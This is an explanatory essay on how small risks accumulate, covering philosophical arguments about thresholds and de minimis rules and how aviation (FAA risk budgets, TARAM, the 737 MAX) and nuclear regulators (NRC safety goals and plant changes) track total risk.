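Some moral theories reject this kind of weighing. An absolutist about killing holds that intentionally killing an innocent person is always wrong, however many lives it would save. But even an absolutist theory has to guide people who do not know all the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives Frank Jackson's example of a doctor whose patient has a minor skin complaint. One drug will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. There are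 two other drugs, one that would cure it completely and one that would kill the patient, and the doctor cannot tell which is which. The natural choice is to prescribe the first drug, even though the doctor knows that one of the others would be better.

In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith (2006) describe a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier. An absolutist allows the shot if the skier means to kill them, but forbids it if the skier is unaware of the danger and therefore innocent. Jackson and Smith ask what the absolutist should do when nobody can be sure which is true.

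An absolutist could permit the shot if the chance that the skier is innocent is low enough. This threshold is a natural compromise between forbidding the shot unless guilt is certain, which would rule out almost any use of force to protect others, and forbidding it only when innocence is certain, which would rule out almost nothing. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) acknowledges that absolutist theories can give enough guidance about risk if people ignore small enough chances of violating a duty, but objects to ignoring them.

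Jackson and Smith's objection needs a second skier, on another slope, who threatens ten other people. With a threshold of 5 percent, chosen here only for illustration, the argument runs as follows:

1. If an action would save people in this way, one ought to do it when the chance of killing an innocent person is below 5 percent, and ought not to when the chance is above 5 percent.
2. Each skier has a 4 percent chance of being innocent, independently of the other. One therefore ought to shoot the skier on the left, and one ought to shoot the skier on the right.
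3. Shooting both is also an action, and it has a 7.8 percent chance of killing at least one innocent person. One therefore ought not to shoot both.
4. If one ought to do each of two things, and can do both, one ought to do both.

Shooting both skiers just is shooting each of them, so the theory requires and forbids the same thing. Lowering the threshold does not help, because two risks just below it still exceed it together. Smaller risks also exceed it once there are enough of them. If each skier had a 1 percent chance of being innocent, the chance of shooting at least one innocent person would pass 5 percent with the sixth skier.

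A defender of the threshold can reject the third premise by arguing that the prohibition protects people one at a time. On this view, the shooter owes it to each skier not to shoot unless that skier is sufficiently likely to be guilty, and does no further wrong by shooting so many that at least one is probably innocent. If 100 skiers each have a 4 percent chance of being innocent, shooting them all would almost certainly kill an innocent person. But the shots would save 1,000 people and kill four innocent people on average, and the defender may think that each of those four was treated properly.

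This reply is reasonable when each step endangers different people. It does not help when the same people bear the risk every time, because each person's risk then grows with the number of steps. A limit on the risk to each person would have to count their total risk across all the steps. This applies to the risk of a global catastrophe, since nearly everyone alive is exposed at every step.

Another reply is to apply the threshold to whole plans or policies instead of single acts. A plan to shoot one skier passes because its risk is 4 percent, while a plan to shoot both fails at 7.8 percent, so the contradiction disappears. But the shooter must then leave ten people to die, with no basis for choosing which ten. Two people could also each plan a single shot, and both plans would pass, although together they carry the same 7.8 percent risk that the rule forbids one person to take. Anyone who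 sets a limit for plans must therefore decide whose plans to count together.

Planners who limit total risk also have to decide when to start counting it. Suppose a planner allows a total risk of at most 10 percent, and each step carries a 1 percent risk of disaster. Ten steps have a total risk of 9.6 percent, just under the limit. If all ten pass safely, they no longer add any risk, and the next ten again have a total risk of 9.6 percent. A planner who restarts the count after every ten steps never exceeds the limit, but a plan for ten such rounds, or 100 steps, has a 63 percent chance of disaster from the outset.

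### Small chances taken many times

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit included treating small chances as if they were zero among five mistakes people make in "moral mathematics". He accepted that people can usually ignore a very small chance, but argued that they should not do so when an act could affect a very large number of people or when the chance will be taken a very large number of times. In those cases, the large number makes up for the smallness of the chance.

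He used voting as an example of large stakes. The chance that one vote decides a national election may be tiny, but the result affects a whole country. To show what happens when a small chance is taken many times, he asked readers to imagine nuclear engineers who ignore any probability of one in a million or less. Suppose each of many components in a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance, on any given day, of failing in a way that would cause a catastrophe. If there are 1,000 such components in each of 100 reactors, the operators take that chance 100,000 times a day. After ten days they have taken it a million times, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63 percent.

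Parfit's remedy was to count each chance at its true size. A component may still be worth having despite a one-in-a-million risk, but an engineer can't argue that it makes no difference because its own risk is negligible. The catastrophe is likely only because the same could be said of each of 100,000 components.

### De minimis rules

Regulators cannot study every remote danger, so some use a *de minimis* rule, which sets a level below which a risk is treated as too small to need attention. Mumpower (1986), in *An Analysis of the de minimis Strategy for Risk Management*, thought such rules were beneficial or harmless in most cases. However, the actual risk they let through can be much higher than the level they set, because the rule applies to each risk separately while people are exposed to all of them. Mumpower therefore argued for judging a rule by the whole portfolio of risks that results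 from it.

Suppose that drinking water contains 500 chemicals, each of which gives everyone who drinks the water a 1 in 10 million chance of cancer each year. All 500 are exempt because each one's risk is below the nominal level of 1 in a million. If 300 million people drink the water, each chemical causes about 30 cases a year. Together they cause about 15,000, and each person's yearly risk is 1 in 20,000, or 50 times the nominal level.

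The number of separate risks also depends on how they are divided. An activity with a 1 percent chance of disaster per year has slightly less than a 1 in a million chance in any 50 minutes. If the de minimis level is 1 in a million, regulators who assess the activity 50 minutes at a time would exempt it, even though its yearly risk is 10,000 times that level. Assessing each part of a machine, each site or each company separately could have the same effect. Rules that limit the danger from each falling satellite don't limit the total danger, and neither do AI policies that consider only the risk each new model adds.

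If a risk is divided into enough parts, each part can seem small enough to ignore, even when death is certain overall. Suppose a machine will kill someone at a random moment tomorrow. A day has 86.4 million milliseconds, so the chance that the person dies in any particular one is about 1 in 86 million. Someone who applied a cut-off of 1 in a million to each millisecond would ignore the risk in all of them.

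Grouping all the ways the same harm could happen before applying the cut-off would repair the rule, but people would then have to find all the related risks before dismissing any one of them as trivial, which is the work the rule was meant to avoid. *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson 2020) presents the general problem as a dilemma: either following the principle means ignoring risks that nobody should ignore, such as a person's sure death, or people with limited time and information cannot follow it.

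*Why De Minimis?* (2007) argues that cut-offs would have no justification if policymakers were fully rational. Some are probably justified for real policymakers, who have limited attention, but it is unclear which ones or how to find out. Limited attention is a good reason not to study a small risk closely, but a much weaker reason to leave it out of the total, because adding upper limits takes little work. An agency that exempts 500 risks of at most 1 in 10 million each can use the union bound to show that together they add at most 1 in 20,000, without investigating any of them.

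### One cut-off for a whole life

Philosophers who defend ignoring tiny probabilities mostly have a different worry, that a minute chance of an enormous reward can count for more than a large benefit that is certain. This can happen because, as *Expected Value Fanaticism* explains, the standard way to compare risky options is to weigh the value of each possible outcome by its probability. Ignoring sufficiently small probabilities avoids the problem. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, discuss this approach under the name "Nicolausian discounting", after the eighteenth-century mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli.

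In 1777, the French naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000 as the cut-off below which a risk can be ignored. That was roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within the next 24 hours, which Buffon observed such men did not worry about. But a risk of 1 in 10,000 per day grows to about 67 percent over 30 years. A 56-year-old man may think he can ignore the chance of dying today, but he would be foolish to repeat that reasoning every day and never make a will.

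Bradley Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, chose a much lower cut-off for himself, about 1 in 2 quadrillion. He also proposed applying the cut-off to all the choices in a lifetime taken together, because each person has only one life. Under this rule, a risk that is negligible when taken once is no longer negligible if someone takes it often enough. People therefore can't dismiss a repeated risk in their own lives by judging each day or trip separately. The rule also gives a principled reason to assess risk over 40,000 trips, as Slovic and colleagues did.

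Adding up each person's risks over a lifetime makes less sense when people impose those risks on one another. Suppose the lifetime cut-off is 1 in 100,000, and a million people each once take an independent one-in-a-million chance of starting a deadly pandemic. Each person's lifetime total is far below the cut-off, but the chance of at least one pandemic is 63 percent. To account for this, the rule would have to add up the risk across everyone who takes it, including people not yet born, and no individual could apply it alone.

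It is also hard to say precisely what a person should ignore. One careful version, *tail discounting*, ranks all outcomes from worst to best and ignores a fixed total probability at each end. Since it counts the extreme outcomes together, nobody can get around it by describing one bad outcome as a thousand slightly different ones. Cibinel (2023) argues that under any precise procedure of this kind, either tiny chances of huge rewards still determine some choices, or preferences run in a circle, so that someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Letting the cut-off vary with the context does not solve the problem.

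Beckstead and Thomas show that the difficulty also arises without cut-offs. In their main example, a dying person has a ticket that guarantees one more year of life and can trade it for one that offers a slightly smaller chance of a much longer life. The trade looks good, and so does the next. If each trade keeps 99.9 percent of the previous chance, then after 10,000 trades the person has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of an almost unimaginably long life, and will otherwise die at once.

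This is the formula for surviving a series of risks, with a 0.1 percent risk at each step. Someone who maximises expected value will consistently accept every trade and the whole series, but many people would think this a terrible mistake. The only ways to avoid accepting the whole series are to refuse some trade that offers far more life for a tiny extra risk, or to deny that a series of improvements must end in something better than the starting point. Beckstead and Thomas found that every theory has to accept one of these three unattractive results.

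### Heaps and the self-torturer

A series in which each step seems harmless may look like the ancient *sorites paradox*. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it from being a heap. If that is always true, one can remove grains until only one is left and still have a heap. The puzzle arises because "heap" is a vague word, with no exact number of grains at which a heap begins.

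Warren Quinn described a more troubling version in *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990). Someone wears a device that delivers an electric current, with settings from 0 to 1,000. The difference between one setting and the next is too small to feel. Once a week the wearer may turn the dial up by one setting in return for $10,000, but can never turn it down. Each time, the money seems worth more than a difference nobody can feel. At the highest settings the wearer is rich, but in such pain that they would gladly give back all the money to return to zero.

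Quinn's puzzle is more like accumulated damage, such as the cracks in the Shuttle's turbine blades, than repeated chances, because the pain from every earlier turn stays with the wearer. The puzzle also depends on each turn adding too little pain to notice, so one can argue that no single turn does any harm.

The total risk from a series of tiny steps would keep growing even if we could perceive every difference and used no vague terms. A 0.1 percent risk of death is hard to feel, but it has an exact size, and if 1,000 people take it, one will die on average. The limit on the total can also be exact. If the limit is 10 percent and each step carries an independent risk of 0.1 percent, 105 steps carry a total risk of 9.97 percent and are allowed. One more step of the same size takes the total to 10.06 percent, which is over the limit.

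Almost everyone would agree that a 63 percent chance of catastrophe is too high and that a one-in-a-billion chance is not, but there is no exact point between them at which the total risk becomes unacceptable. It is therefore hard to explain why a total of 9.97 percent after 105 steps should be tolerable and 10.06 percent after 106 should not. Someone who wants to take the 106th step can fairly say that it is no worse than the 105th.

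Quinn's solution was for the self-torturer to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even if one more turn later seemed worthwhile. Speed limits work in a similar way. Driving does not suddenly become dangerous at 100 km/h, but the law needs a specific number, and a slightly higher or lower one would work almost as well. The same is true of a limit on total risk, as long as people do not move it whenever it gets in the way. If they raise it by a tenth of a percentage point each time someone wants to take another step, the result is *risk creep*, in which the total rises through increases that each seem too small to refuse.

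## How does aviation divide a total risk among many parts?

Aviation regulators set a total allowed risk for the whole aircraft and divide it among the possible dangerous failures. Their best-known limit is that any one catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. That limit is one share of a *risk budget*, a fixed total of allowed risk that people divide among parts, periods or actors and can use up.

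### Where one in a billion comes from

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, applies the figure under airworthiness rule 25.1309, which covers the equipment and systems of large airliners. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), it began with the British regulators who certified Concorde in the 1960s. They reasoned as follows:

1. Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours.
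2. Roughly 10 percent of them came from hazards in the design of the aircraft's systems.
3. Systems should therefore cause less than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours.
4. Analyzing every hazard to prove that the total stayed below this limit was impractical. The regulators instead assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 *catastrophic failure conditions* and gave each an equal share, which came to 1 in a billion (10^-9) per flight hour.

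A failure condition is the state an aircraft is in after one or more failures, such as having no working flight controls. The FAA calls a failure condition catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. If 100 catastrophic conditions each have a 1 in a billion chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is at most 1 in 10 million, by the union bound.

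The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 to keep catastrophic accidents from becoming more likely as designers gave aircraft more systems whose failure could be fatal. The 2024 guidance keeps the same values. It accompanied a new rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which standardized how manufacturers assess systems. Less serious failures may happen more often, up to about 1 in 10 million per flight hour for a failure that could seriously injure or kill a few people, and about 1 in 100,000 for one that significantly reduces safety margins.

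The budget covers only part of the danger of flying. Separate rules deal with airframe strength and engines that burst, for example, and the FAA does not think anyone can usefully put numbers on pilots' errors. It also warns that its figures "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations". They help engineers judge a design, but a low calculated probability does not make a design acceptable if experience shows that the failure can happen.

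Engineers also cannot use a low calculated probability to justify a design in which one failure could destroy the aircraft. They must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however unlikely, and design the aircraft to survive it. The FAA makes only narrow exceptions. In practice, the one-in-a-billion limit therefore applies mostly to combinations of failures.

### Testing the budget

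British regulators once divided the total risk among about 100 catastrophic conditions, and their successors kept the limit this set for each one. A manufacturer must show that each condition meets its limit, but does not have to add up the risks. The total therefore depends on whether there really are about 100 conditions.

If an aircraft has 300 catastrophic conditions, all exactly at the limit, its systems may cause three severe accidents per 10 million hours, three times the original budget. To stay within the budget, each condition would need a limit of 1 in 3 billion. More complex aircraft are likely to have more ways to fail, so a fixed limit for each condition lets the total risk rise with complexity, which the FAA set out to prevent. Many conditions may be far below their limits, which would reduce the total. But the FAA may also accept a calculated risk up to three times the limit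 as being "on the order of" 1 in a billion.

Shared causes of failure can add more to the total risk than extra failure conditions do. Suppose that an aircraft crashes only if two flight computers both fail, and that each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both computers fail in the same one-hour flight is 1 in 10 billion, a tenth of the limit. But if just 1 percent of one computer's failures have a cause that also disables the other, the chance is about 1 in 10 million. That is 100 times the limit for this one condition, and equals the entire risk budget for all the aircraft's systems.

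The FAA therefore counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Engineers look for equipment packed so closely together that one fault could damage several systems. They also consider outside events such as bird strikes, burst tires and lightning, as well as mistakes in design, manufacturing or maintenance that could affect every copy of a part.

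If the accident rate per flight hour stays fixed, the number of accidents grows with traffic. Suppose the world's airliners fly 70 million hours a year, a rough figure for current traffic. A rate of 1 in 10 million hours then allows seven severe accidents a year caused by aircraft systems. If traffic doubles, the same rate allows 14, although a passenger on any one flight is as safe as before. Keeping the number at seven would require halving the rate.

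| Situation | Severe accidents allowed per 10 million hours | Severe accidents allowed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 conditions, all at the limit | 1 | 7 |
| One of the 100 has a shared cause, as in the example | 2 | 14 |
| 300 conditions, all at the limit | 3 | 21 |
| 100 conditions, traffic doubles | 1 | 14 |
| 300 conditions, traffic doubles | 3 | 42 |

These limits are the maximum allowed risks, not forecasts. The FAA has kept the old values because it believes aircraft designed under them have proved acceptably safe in service. But a risk budget based on the accident rate of the 1960s becomes less demanding as flying gets safer. If the overall rate fell to one severe accident per 5 million hours, an allowance of 1 in 10 million for systems would be half of the total instead of a tenth.

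New kinds of aircraft also add to the exposure. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that European regulators plan to apply the same limit of 1 in a billion to electric air taxis that carry passengers over cities. Even if each air taxi were as safe per hour as the rule intends, a large fleet could still add to the number of accidents each year.

A large fleet can also make the FAA's numerical limit hard to reconcile with its verbal definition, which says that a catastrophic condition should not be expected to occur during the whole operational life of all aircraft of a type. If a type has 4,800 aircraft and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the fleet will fly 432 million hours. A condition exactly at the limit would then have a 35 percent chance of occurring at least once. With 100 such conditions, the fleet would have about 43 catastrophic accidents on average.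 Ideally, the FAA wants no such failures on any type of airliner, but it certifies one type at a time.

### Counting accidents over a fleet's life

The FAA has another method, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), for defects that come to light once an aircraft is in service. It estimates how much harm a defect will do over the remaining life of the whole fleet if nobody is required to fix it. For a part that fails at a constant rate, the calculation is:

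expected deaths = failures per flight hour × remaining flight hours × chance that a failure causes a crash × share of people aboard who die × number of people aboard

Leaving out the last term gives the number of *weighted events*, in which a crash that kills everyone aboard counts as one and a crash that kills half counts as one-half.

In March 2025 the FAA published a revised draft of its *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* for comment, according to *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025) by MARPA, a parts makers' association. The draft works through an example of an imaginary airliner with a faulty control unit in its entertainment system. A capacitor in the unit has short-circuited nine times in 8.64 million flight hours. An average of 335 aircraft will each fly 2.1 hours a day for another 33 years, or about 8.5 million hours in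 total, so engineers should expect about nine more short circuits.

One of the first nine short circuits burned through its container. The engineers judge that 1 in 20 such burns would start a fire that the crew could not control, and that 9 in 10 of those fires would bring the aircraft down. A short circuit therefore has about a 0.5 percent chance of causing a crash, and the expected number of crashes across the fleet is about 0.044. In past crashes of this kind, 68 percent of the people aboard died, so the total is 0.03 weighted events.

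The FAA's guideline for the rest of the fleet's life is 0.02 weighted events, so the defect appears to need a compulsory repair. But the risk to a passenger is about 3.5 in a billion per flight hour, almost 30 times lower than the separate guideline of 1 in 10 million. The defect exceeds the guidelines only when the FAA adds up the risk across all the aircraft and all their remaining years.

For aircraft that carry 150 people or more, the guideline is three expected deaths. The two guidelines match at 150 people, since three deaths divided by 150 is 0.02. Applying the three-death guideline to smaller aircraft would let them crash more often. The imaginary airliner carries 78 people, so the faulty units would cause about 2.3 deaths on average, and the defect would pass under that guideline.

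TARAM's estimate of a fleet's risk doubles if the fleet is expected to fly twice as many hours, whereas the design limit stays the same. But the FAA considers one defect at a time. Fifty unrelated defects in a fleet, each at 0.019 weighted events, could add up to almost one expected fatal crash, even though none of them would reach the guideline.

Under the draft handbook, the guidelines are advisory, and exceeding one does not compel action. A review board also considers how reliable the estimate is and other factors. According to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*, however, a result above 0.02 requires the FAA to issue at least an airworthiness directive, a binding order to airlines to correct an unsafe condition.

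### The Boeing 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia. A faulty sensor had overstated the angle at which the wing met the air, and software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Eight days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to handle such a failure. Boeing began to redesign the software.

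According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, FAA engineers also used TARAM to estimate the risk of further crashes, in an analysis prepared on December 3, 2018. They assumed that only 1 pilot in 100 would fail to react correctly if MCAS activated by mistake. Even so, they forecast more than 15 fatal crashes and more than 2,900 deaths over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft if nobody fixed the software. The Columbian gives the exact figures as 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths. The FAA assumed that each crash would kill everyone aboard and some people on the ground, so the forecast was more than 700 times the guideline of 0.02 weighted events.

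The committee's report puts the fleet's expected life at 30 years, which means about one crash every two years, while Good Morning America reported about 45 years, or one crash every three years.

The risk per hour looked much less alarming. If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, 15.4 crashes would amount to one per 28 million flight hours. That is well within the guideline of 1 in 10 million for an individual passenger's risk, but about 36 times the design limit for a single catastrophic condition.

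A review board in Seattle considered the analysis on December 11, and the FAA let the aircraft keep flying. It expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019 and relied on pilots to cope until then. The committee could not establish which senior FAA leaders knew of the forecast. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, said he was not familiar with its details. When he briefed the committee's leaders in February 2019, he called the crash a "one-off".

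Waiting could have seemed reasonable given the forecast. Over 30 years, it implies about one crash for every 9,400 years of flying by a single aircraft. If 387 aircraft, the number in service by March 2019, had flown for the seven months until July, the chance of another crash would have been a little over 2 percent. That risk might seem acceptable to keep a fleet flying while engineers finish a repair, but a regulator who accepted 50 such waits, each with a 2 percent risk, would have a 64 percent chance of at least one crash.

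Even this wait meant an expected three to five deaths, depending on whether the fleet's life was 45 or 30 years. The FAA's later draft handbook would allow only one expected death during a repair program meant to prevent a second catastrophic accident on a passenger flight.

On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing everyone aboard. By the FAA's forecast, which assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly, the chance of a crash in the three months since the analysis had been about 1 percent. If one pilot in three would have failed, the chance would have been about 30 percent. The second crash was therefore strong evidence that the assumption about pilots had been too optimistic.

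Boeing already had reason to doubt that assumption. The House Transportation Committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the failure in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. In its guidance, the FAA expected pilots to react in about four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test.

The system for certifying designs had missed the same weakness. Boeing's engineers had identified false readings from a single sensor as a possible failure, but left them out of their analysis of single and combined failures. They had also judged that repeated activation of MCAS would be no worse than a single activation. The design's only backup was the pilots, whose errors the FAA does not try to quantify. An FAA draft review in February 2019 nevertheless found that Boeing had complied with the rules. The limit on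 each catastrophic condition does not apply to a condition that engineers have wrongly judged to be survivable.

Regulators in China, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries grounded the aircraft within two days of the second crash. The FAA at first said it had no basis for doing so. It grounded the fleet on March 13, after Boeing showed it that the two flights had followed similar paths and that wreckage from the second pointed to MCAS. The aircraft was still grounded 18 months later, when the committee finished its report. According to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022), the conditions for its return included individual inspections of aircraft, FAA approval of US airlines' pilot training and a review of Boeing's changes by independent experts.

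Later reviews disputed the FAA's inputs more than its arithmetic. HSToday reported that the Transportation Department's inspector general found the agency had acted in line with its procedures for assessing risk after an accident. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* adds that those procedures were a decade old and that the FAA lacked usable data on human behavior. The FAA had waited to ground the fleet because it wanted more detailed evidence, not because managers had overruled their staff. It accepted all seven of the inspector general's recommendations.

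The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that the FAA had only one recognized expert in the method, and recommended that the agency appoint several and update the handbook with current accident rates. The FAA's administrator, Stephen Dickson, had already told Congress that certification should move away from an "item-by-item approach" and consider how all of an aircraft's systems and its crew interact (House Transportation Committee hearing record, 2020).

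### What made the budget workable

The British regulators could set a total risk because airliners had already flown and crashed often enough for them to estimate it from the record. TARAM analysts use the same kind of record to find what share of the people aboard usually die in a given type of crash. They also use it to check their estimates, by calculating how many accidents a defect should already have caused and comparing that with the actual number.

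Investigators can use a long flight record to check the total risk even when they can't check the share assigned to each part. At 70 million flight hours a year, a rate of one accident caused by aircraft systems per 10 million hours would produce about seven such accidents a year. If there were three times as many, investigators would probably notice within a year or two.

Engineers also understand most of the parts. Airlines use similar pumps, valves and computers on many aircraft, and their maintenance records show how often these parts fail. Engineers can then work out which combinations of failures would be catastrophic and estimate how likely each one is. The FAA admits that failure data are often imprecise, so it asks manufacturers to be cautious. Where the parts are unfamiliar, or where safety depends on how a surprised pilot will react, the same calculation can look precise even though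 it depends on a guess.

Finally, one authority can enforce the limits. Manufacturers need its approval before an aircraft enters service, and it can later order repairs or stop a whole fleet from flying. This lets officials correct a mistaken estimate, but only if they act in time. Between the two 737 MAX crashes, airlines received nearly 150 more of the aircraft, all with the defective software.

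## How does nuclear safety keep track of risks that accumulate?

Nuclear regulators use numerical limits, as aviation regulators do when they divide a total risk among an aircraft's possible failures. Their best-known limit applies to one reactor for one year, so the total risk grows with the number of reactors and the years they run. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also asks owners to track how small changes to a plant add up. Regulators and employers record the dose that radiation workers and astronauts accumulate over years.

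### The 1986 safety goals

After investigating the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a presidential commission urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to explain more clearly how safe reactors should be. In 1986 the NRC responded with a policy statement, whose history Hossein Nourbakhsh traces in the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. The statement sets two qualitative goals: individuals should bear no significant extra risk from nuclear plants, and the risk to society should be no worse than that of competing ways to generate electricity.

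Two numerical objectives support them:

- For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk of dying in all other accidents.
- For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

In the 1980s about 1 American in 2,000 died in an accident each year, and about 1 in 500 died of cancer. The objectives therefore come to about 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000 a year.

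Both objectives limit the risk to individuals. The NRC's independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards pointed out in 1985 that the cancer objective does not limit the risk to society, because it does not account for how many people are affected. As with air traffic, doubling the number of plants would double the expected deaths, even if the risk to people near each plant stayed the same.

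The advisers' own trial proposal of 1980 had included limits on the risk to society that scaled with the electricity produced. They proposed a goal of fewer than two delayed cancer deaths, and an upper limit of ten, for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, which is slightly more than a large reactor generates in a year. Estimates at the time were that pollution from a coal plant would kill between 10 and 200 people for the same output.

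### One in 10,000 per reactor-year

*Core damage* means that a reactor's fuel loses cooling and overheats enough to break up or melt. The *core damage frequency* is the expected number of such events per reactor-year. Core damage may not harm anyone outside the plant if the containment building holds, but it is easier to estimate than deaths.

Drafts of the policy in 1982 and 1983 would have limited the chance of a large-scale core melt to 1 in 10,000 (10^-4) per reactor-year. The commissioners left this limit out of the final statement. In 1990 they called it a "very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging rules on accident prevention, but said the NRC should not impose it as a requirement. The goals are not a regulation either, and, according to an NRC staff paper, they do not cover protecting workers.

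Some early proposals for this figure considered the whole industry. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, suggested it in 1981 so that all the reactors expected to operate would together have an accident as serious as Three Mile Island only once in several decades. At a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year for each reactor, a fleet of 250 would have one such accident every 40 years on average.

Analysts at the company General Atomics started from the projected lifetime of the entire US nuclear program. They linked a frequency of 1 in 10,000 to events with an even chance of happening during the program, and considered events rarer than 1 in a million 99 percent certain never to happen. For a program of 7,000 reactor-years, the formula for cumulative probability gives nearly the same answers, a 50 percent chance of the first kind of event and a 0.7 percent chance of the second.

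The benchmark is hard to reconcile with another part of the 1986 statement, in which the commissioners promised to seek "reasonable assurance" that no US plant would have a severe core damage accident. If 100 reactors each exactly meet the benchmark, the chance of at least one such accident is 1 percent a year and 33 percent over 40 years.

### The world's record

The world has about 440 power reactors. If each had a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year, core damage would occur somewhere once every 23 years on average, with a 36 percent chance of at least one event in any decade. Many reactors have much lower calculated frequencies. International advisers have recommended a stricter target of 1 in 100,000 a year for new plants. A fleet of the same size that met this target would average one event in about 230 years.

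Power reactors have so far run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so at the benchmark rate we would expect two events. The actual number depends on what counts as an event.

| What is counted | Number | Rate per reactor-year | Average gap for 440 reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents with severe core damage: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 15 years |
| Reactors damaged in those accidents | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 9 years |
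| The three accidents, plus fuel melting at Fermi 1 (1966) and at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980) | 6 | 1 in 3,300 | 8 years |

Three accidents are compatible with the benchmark. A world fleet exactly at the benchmark would have had three or more accidents about 32 percent of the time, and six or more less than 2 percent of the time. The count of five damaged reactors is harder to interpret because a single tsunami led to three of the meltdowns, at Fukushima in 2011, so those three were not independent.

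Published estimates differ for the same reason. Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence (2012), in *Global risk of radioactive fallout after major nuclear reactor accidents*, counted only the reactors that caused the worst releases, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. Four in 14,500 reactor-years is about 1 in 3,600, which they rounded down to 1 in 5,000. For 440 reactors, that is one such release every 11 years. Counting Fukushima as a single accident would have halved the unrounded rate.

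Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017) measured accidents by cost in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*. They found slightly more than one event a year costing over $20 million, most of them far less serious than a meltdown. They estimated a 50 percent chance of an event at least as costly as Three Mile Island within 10 to 20 years, and of one at least as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years. If the rate is constant, the first estimate implies an average of 14 to 29 years between events, close to the 23 years that the benchmark allows.

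These averages cover several decades of changing designs and rules. Today's reactors may be safer, but the record since Fukushima is too short to show it. About 6,000 reactor-years have passed without another core damage accident. The chance of going that long without one is 55 percent at the benchmark rate and 16 percent at a rate of 1 in 3,300 reactor-years.

### Approving changes to a plant

Owners often want to change a plant after the NRC has licensed it, for example by testing a valve less often. Some changes raise the risk slightly. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), explains how owners can justify these changes.

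A *probabilistic risk assessment* is a model of the ways an accident could happen. Engineers list events that could start one, such as a fire, a flood or a burst pipe. They then work out which further failures would lead to core damage, and add up the frequencies of all these sequences. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites recent proposals to adapt such methods from nuclear power and aviation to advanced AI.

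For a proposed change, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The owner estimates the plant's present core damage frequency. This is the baseline, and ideally it already reflects all earlier changes.
2. The owner estimates the frequency with the change in place. The difference is the marginal risk.
3. The NRC compares both numbers with a chart that has the baseline along the bottom and the increase up the side.
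4. The owner repeats the comparison for large early releases of radioactive material, which could kill people nearby before they can get away. All the limits for these are ten times lower.

The chart divides changes that raise the core damage frequency into three regions.

| Increase per reactor-year | Region | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | III | Considers the change even if nobody has calculated the total |
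| From 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | II | Considers it only if the owner can reasonably show that the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | I | Does not normally consider it |

A change that lowers the frequency passes this test automatically. To get approval, the owner must also preserve safety margins and several independent layers of protection, and monitor the results. The NRC calls the boundaries between the regions "intentionally blurry" and reviews a request more closely as its numbers approach them.

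The NRC will normally consider increases of up to a tenth of the benchmark for the whole reactor. The advisers had supported a similar principle in 1985, that no single major issue should account for more than about 10 percent of any numerical objective. But many small increases can still add up, so a limit on each change limits the total only if someone keeps count of the changes.

Suppose a plant starts with a core damage frequency of 50 per million reactor-years, half the benchmark of 100 per million. Its owner then makes 100 changes, each adding 0.99 per million, so every change falls in Region III. The 51st change takes the plant past the benchmark. All 100 together add 99 per million, which raises the plant's total to 149 per million, or about 1 in 6,700.

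For one plant, the chance of core damage over 40 years rises only from 0.2 to 0.6 percent. If 100 plants did the same, the chance of at least one core damage accident among them in that time would rise from 18 to 45 percent.

Larger changes reach the limit sooner. If the same owner asked for increases of 9 per million each, which fall in Region II, the fifth would bring the total to 95 per million. The NRC would normally refuse to consider the sixth, which would bring it to 104. An owner could avoid this check by splitting each large change into ten small ones, unless reviewers looked at them together.

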